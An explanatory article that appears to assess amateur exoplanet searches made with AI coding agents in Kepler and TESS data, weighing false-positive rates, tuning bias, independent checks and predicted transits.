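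The choice of stars determines how to interpret the ten known planets. The NASA Exoplanet Archive credits Kepler with 2,787 confirmed planets, nearly all of them around its targets. A random sample of 100,000 stars would contain very different numbers of these planets depending on where it came from:

| Stars searched | Known planets expected | Share recovered, if ten were found |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler's targets | About 1,390 | 0.7% |
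| The whole Kepler Bonus catalogue | About 460 | 2% |
| Only stars that were not targets | Very few | Could be high |

In the first two cases, the search would have missed almost all the known planets. The number of signals also makes the first case unlikely. Kepler's final catalogue has about one planet candidate for every 50 stars searched, so 100,000 targets should have yielded about 2,000 candidates, not 200 signals. Bond therefore probably searched mainly non-targets, or removed most stars with known planets beforehand.

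If the two highlighted stars were not targets, Kepler's official search never examined them, so it didn't overlook their signals. The discovery would come from searching neglected data, as with much of the K2 catalogue.

### How many of the 200 signals are planets?

송 (2026), in *코덱스 쓴 아마추어 천문학자, NASA 자료서 외계행성 후보 찾았지만 확정은 아직 없다*, reports that the website Tech Times criticized OpenAI's post for giving no false-positive rate. Tech Times also points out that recovering ten known planets shows that the program can detect planets, but not how many of its other signals are false.

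Even the evidence from the ten planets could be weaker than it seems. Bond and Codex revised the program according to how well it performed. If they measured performance by whether it found these same planets, its success was partly a result of the tuning. A fairer test would use real or simulated planets that played no part in the revisions.

An earlier catalogue gives a rough idea of how many planet candidates to expect among neighbouring stars. In *Kepler Bonus*, Martínez-Palomera, Hedges and colleagues (2021) extracted light curves for 9,327 stars in patches of sky that Kepler recorded as background, and found one planet candidate. At that rate, 100,000 stars would yield about 11. A rate based on one candidate is very uncertain, but even a true rate five times higher would yield only about 55. The earlier team may have searched less thoroughly than Bond, but the comparison still suggests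 that many of Bond's signals are not planets.

Neighbouring stars also carry a higher risk of contamination, because each lies close to a Kepler target that is often brighter. The newer catalogue can help identify which star caused a dip. Martínez-Palomera, Hedges and Dotson used it to trace the dips of one false positive to their source. However, their method could not separate stars less than one arcsecond apart, so it kept only the brighter of each such pair.

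### The SETI Institute's check

Bond contacted an astronomer at the SETI Institute, who ran an independent search and found the same two signals. Faisal identifies the astronomer as Gajjar, who described the first checks as encouraging and said further observations would reveal more.

The check is good evidence that the repeated dips are in Kepler's data and that the AI did not invent them. A coding agent can write a program with a subtle error, but two separate searches are unlikely to contain the same one.

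The agreement between the two searches is much weaker evidence that planets caused the signals than that the signals are present in the data. Tech Times notes that both searches used the same Kepler light curves, so an eclipsing pair of stars, or an instrument fault that had affected the measurements, would appear in both. The reports describe a check of only two signals, presumably among the most convincing, so it provides little evidence about the other 200 or so.

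The usual tests to check for eclipsing stars need no new observations, but none of the reports includes results from these tests for the two stars. According to OpenAI, finding out whether the signals come from planets could take months or years.

### Byrd's search of 19 million stars

Ethan Byrd, the founder of an email infrastructure company called Primitive, worked independently of Bond. After trying several AI models, Byrd chose OpenAI's Astra and planned two searches, a broad one for planets and one limited to planets in the habitable zone. Astra reviewed the published methods, wrote the software and made the first checks of promising signals.

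The searches covered about 19 million stars in data from TESS and other public archives. The first pass produced 49 candidates. Byrd has sent one of the strongest to TESS mission researchers, who have not yet reported a result, and is preparing to send two more.

Byrd's list is very short for 19 million stars, with fewer than three candidates per million. T16 found about 205 per million, a rate that would give roughly 3,900 candidates for 19 million stars. The software may have kept only exceptionally strong signals, or it may have missed most of the detectable planets, so the short list is not necessarily reliable.

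Known planets could help distinguish between these explanations. The NASA Exoplanet Archive credits TESS with 1,027 confirmed planets. Byrd could report how many of them orbit the stars searched and how many of those the software recovered, but none of the reports gives these numbers. Faisal says Byrd has promised a paper and a release of the data, which would let other researchers repeat the search.

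They would also need to know which model Byrd used, but OpenAI's post doesn't specify the version of Astra. Byrd announced the 49 candidates on X on 24 October, more than three weeks before OpenAI made GPT-6.2 Astra available to developers, so the first pass presumably used an earlier version.

### Writing the software and judging the signals

One use of coding agents in these searches is to write a conventional search program. Other people can then read the code and check it for mistakes, as they could if a person had written it. Running it again on the same data should produce the same signals.

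An agent that judges the signals itself, as the second agent in Bond's program may do, is harder to assess because its answers could vary from one run to the next. Zink's team had a milder version of this problem with borderline K2 signals and repeated the vetting 50 times to see which ones usually passed. Researchers could test an agent in the same way. They could also give it simulated planets and upside-down light curves to measure how often it misses planets and how often it accepts false signals. Neither Bond nor Byrd is known to have run these tests.

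Kevin Hardegree-Ullman, one of the astronomers behind the K2 catalogue, expects people to keep using AI tools to "string together publicly available code" for searches and basic vetting. He told Wright (2026, *Did Claude Help an Amateur Astronomer Discover a New Planet?*) that the tools won't necessarily help confirm planets. Astronomers already have more candidates than telescopes can check, so more amateur searches could add to the backlog without increasing the number of confirmed planets.

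### Predicting the next transits

Wright's article is about Pavel Rabtsevich, a product manager in Spain with no formal training in astronomy. Rabtsevich gave TESS measurements of about 126,000 stars to three AI tools: Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and TypeSafe's Jev. Rabtsevich chose which tests to run and which results to keep, and used the models to check one another. The work took about two weeks and included a stronger test than recovering a dip from the same data.

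The search led to TIC 4206066, a star about 116 light-years away that seems to dim every 3.18 days. If a planet is responsible, it is about 1.4 times as wide as Earth. Wright calls the measurements "unmistakable", but a planet that size would dim a Sun-sized star by only about 165 parts per million. The dip should be a little deeper for this star, which is slightly smaller than the Sun, but still close to the level at which RAVEN becomes unreliable.

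Rabtsevich found the signal in data from late 2025 and early 2026, then saw the same dips in observations from 2018 and 2020. Claude Code used each pair of these three datasets to predict when the dips would occur in the third, and was right in all three cases. This is useful evidence against random noise, although Rabtsevich had seen the dips in all three datasets before running the test.

New observations avoid that problem. At Rabtsevich's request, the TESS team agreed to measure the star every two minutes from 31 October to 26 November 2026, long enough for about eight transits. Rabtsevich published the predicted times beforehand and promised to report the result either way. No result is known. Dips at the predicted times would make noise a very unlikely explanation, but eclipsing stars also produce dips at regular intervals.

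An independent researcher in Utah has already run this kind of test on a different TESS signal. In *A Sub-Earth-Sized TESS Planet Candidate*, Tripp (2026) used public data from 2019 to 2023 to predict when a planet should transit in 2026. The new data, which were not used to find the signal, showed a dip of 304 ± 43 parts per million at the predicted times. Tripp then scrambled the new data in 105 ways, and none produced a dip as deep. The abstract does not mention AI.

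Tripp still does not claim a validated planet. GJ 774 is a pair of small stars less than one TESS pixel apart, and the planet could orbit either of them. Most of the evidence favours the brighter star, GJ 774 A. But in the 2026 data, about 40% of the dimming seems to come from its companion's position, and Tripp cannot explain why. A ground-based telescope that can separate the two stars could show which one dims.
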